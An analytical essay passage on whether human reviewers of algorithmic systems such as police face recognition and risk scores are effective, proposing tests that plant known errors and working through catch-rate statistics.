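Green assumes that the policies rely on reviewers to protect people from a system's mistakes. This is broadly right, but some policies rely on reviewers more than others. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, oversight is meant to deal in particular with risks that remain after a supplier has met the Act's other requirements. In the UK, a reviewer's involvement can decide whether a person gets certain safeguards, so Green's criticism applies more strongly there.

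His next premise is that people can't do this job. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that an agency can't assume its reviewers will catch errors. Reviewers in most experiments missed a large share of the errors and also overruled correct outputs, but Allegheny's staff noticed many of the scores that were too low.

Green then claims that having a reviewer makes institutions more willing to use systems they would otherwise consider too unreliable or controversial. This is harder to prove, because nobody can observe what an agency would have done without the reviewer. British police returned to a lower search threshold when they knew the algorithm's error rates were uneven, and the Home Office has pointed to human checks as a safeguard. That fits Green's claim, but the police also wanted the extra leads and might have made the same choice without a reviewer.

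Finally, he argues that the policies let agencies and suppliers escape responsibility, because the reviewer appears to have made the mistake. Elish's aviation cases show how this can happen, but it isn't inevitable, since Williams sued the city of Detroit and its police chief as well as the detective.

If all four premises are true, requiring human review can leave people worse off than admitting that nobody is checking. The psychologist Spatola reaches a similar conclusion in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) and warns that oversight could become "procedural theater".

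The main reply is that an agency can be required to prove that its reviewers are effective before it starts using a system. Green largely agrees. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, provide evidence for any human oversight they propose, and then seek public approval. If an agency's reviewers passed such a test, that would answer his doubts about their ability. The agency would find it much harder to cite its reviewers as a reason to adopt the system if they failed.

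The reply is weaker if the agency writes its own test, chooses its own pass mark and publishes only good results, so an outside body should approve the test in advance. Somebody also has to enforce the requirement, given that only 12 of 43 British police forces could show that they had met a rule to audit 1% of their face searches.

The law could support a requirement to test human reviewers. UK ministers, for example, have the power to define meaningful human involvement, and could probably define it to exclude reviewers who haven't been tested.

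### Planting known errors

The most direct test is to give reviewers some wrong outputs on purpose and count how many they reject. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners check. A similar test could work for police face searches.

1. Before the test, the force decides what catch rate and wrongful override rate it will accept, and what it will do if its reviewers fail.
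2. An independent tester assembles cases with known answers. Some contain false matches and others contain correct ones, because a test with only false matches would reward a reviewer who rejected everything.
3. The tester mixes these cases into ordinary work. Reviewers know that the force runs tests, but not which cases are part of one.
4. The software records each decision, the time it took and the reviewer's reasons.
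5. A comparable group of reviewers judges the same pairs without knowing what the system decided.
6. The tester repeats the exercise with new cases after several months of use.

The group without the system's answers provides the unaided baseline. If it misses the same false matches, hiding the output won't help.

Records of how long reviewers take and the reasons they give help explain a poor result. A reviewer who accepts false matches after a few seconds may need a smaller workload, while one who accepts them after studying them for ten minutes may need to be replaced by someone better at matching faces. These records can't substitute for measuring the share of errors a reviewer catches, since a slow reviewer with detailed notes may still miss most of them.

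The repeat test matters because reviewers may check less as they get used to a system. Spatola reports from his own research that people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers. When those systems later made mistakes, people were worse at noticing even obvious ones. A force that retests after nine months should keep its records longer than the six months the AI Act requires for system logs.

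The same method can test investigators. The tester could give them a fictional case file containing a false match and a work diary that puts the suspect in another city, then see whether they find the diary before they ask for an arrest.

An agency can test review of risk scores by planting an error in the data behind one, such as someone else's conviction. This would show whether staff notice false inputs, but not whether they notice a bad forecast from accurate data.

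### A worked example

Suppose a force tests its operators with 600 known cases.

| Planted cases | Number | Rejected by operators | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False matches | 60 | 36 | 60% (catch rate) | 47% to 71% |
| Correct matches | 540 | 27 | 5% (wrongful override rate) | 3.5% to 7.2% |

The intervals come from the Wilson formula, which works well for small samples:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

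Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.6 and n = 60, the formula gives 0.594 ± 0.120, or about 47% to 71%.

If the force had promised a catch rate of at least 50%, this test wouldn't show that it had kept that promise, because the true rate could plausibly be 47%. Operators would have needed to catch 38 of the 60 for the whole interval to lie above 50%. With four times as many false matches and the same 60% catch rate, the interval would narrow to 54–66%.

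The formula treats every case as a separate piece of evidence. If only three operators took part, or if they all judged the same few pairs, the true uncertainty would be larger.

The force also can't read the benefit of review directly from the table, because one test case in ten was a false match. If only one match in 100 is false in ordinary work, the same operators would catch 6 false matches in every 1,000 matches and overrule about 50 correct ones. The review would be worthwhile only if accepting a false match did more than about eight times as much harm as losing a correct one. Many people would say that a wrongful arrest does that much harm, but the force should have to make that argument openly.

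Suppose the comparison group, which didn't see the system's answers, rejected 48 of the 60 false matches (80%). Seeing those answers then appears to have lowered the catch rate by 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 36 points. That would be good evidence of harmful deference, though its exact size would remain uncertain.

Six months later, the operators catch 28 of 60 new false matches (47%). This fall of 13 points has a margin of error of about 18 points, so it could be due to chance and doesn't show that the operators have become complacent. The force would need roughly 220 false matches in each test to have a good chance of detecting a fall of that size. It should also swap the two sets of cases between groups of operators, in case the second set was harder.

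### Why a good result can mislead

Planted errors may be too easy to spot if the tester pairs the suspect with random strangers. The tester should instead search the database for people known not to be in it and use the lookalikes it returns.

Real false matches from old cases are another source, but the force can use only the ones that somebody eventually noticed. Those that went unnoticed may be the most convincing.

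Operators may also recognise a test. A planted image might have an unusual file name, or colleagues might warn each other that a tester is in the building. People who know they are being tested will probably look harder. After the exercise, the tester can ask operators to guess which cases were planted. If they guess well, or if they caught a much larger share of the planted errors they suspected than of those they didn't, the measured catch rate is higher than it would be in ordinary work.

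A harder problem is that real errors are rare, and operators probably stay more alert in a test where one case in ten is a false match. The tester can plant fewer false matches, but then the test takes much longer. With one planted in every 100 cases, ten operators who each review 24 searches a day would together need 25 working days to see 60 false matches. With one in 1,000, they would need 250 days.

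Regularly planting errors might keep operators alert, but the measured catch rate would then apply only while the planting continued. A force that stopped after a good result could no longer rely on that rate.

Testing in live work also raises ethical questions. A planted match names someone as a possible criminal, and if it reached an investigator by mistake, it could lead to the kind of arrest the test is meant to prevent. The force can reduce this risk by using photographs of volunteers and having the software withdraw each planted match as soon as the operator decides. In a hospital, nobody should attach a false suggestion to a current patient's scan. Doctors could instead review old scans with known diagnoses, although they might realise that no patient was waiting for the result.

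The test also takes operators away from real cases. At 20 minutes each, 600 planted searches would take 200 hours. A small force could use fewer correct matches or share a test with neighbouring forces.

Staff need to know how their employer will use the test results. If operators expect punishment for every planted error they miss, their safest response is to reject anything doubtful, which would raise both the catch rate and the wrongful override rate. Reporting results only for the whole team would reduce that pressure but hide an operator who accepts everything. A force could give individual results to operators and their trainers first, and remove someone from the work only if they do badly in repeated tests.
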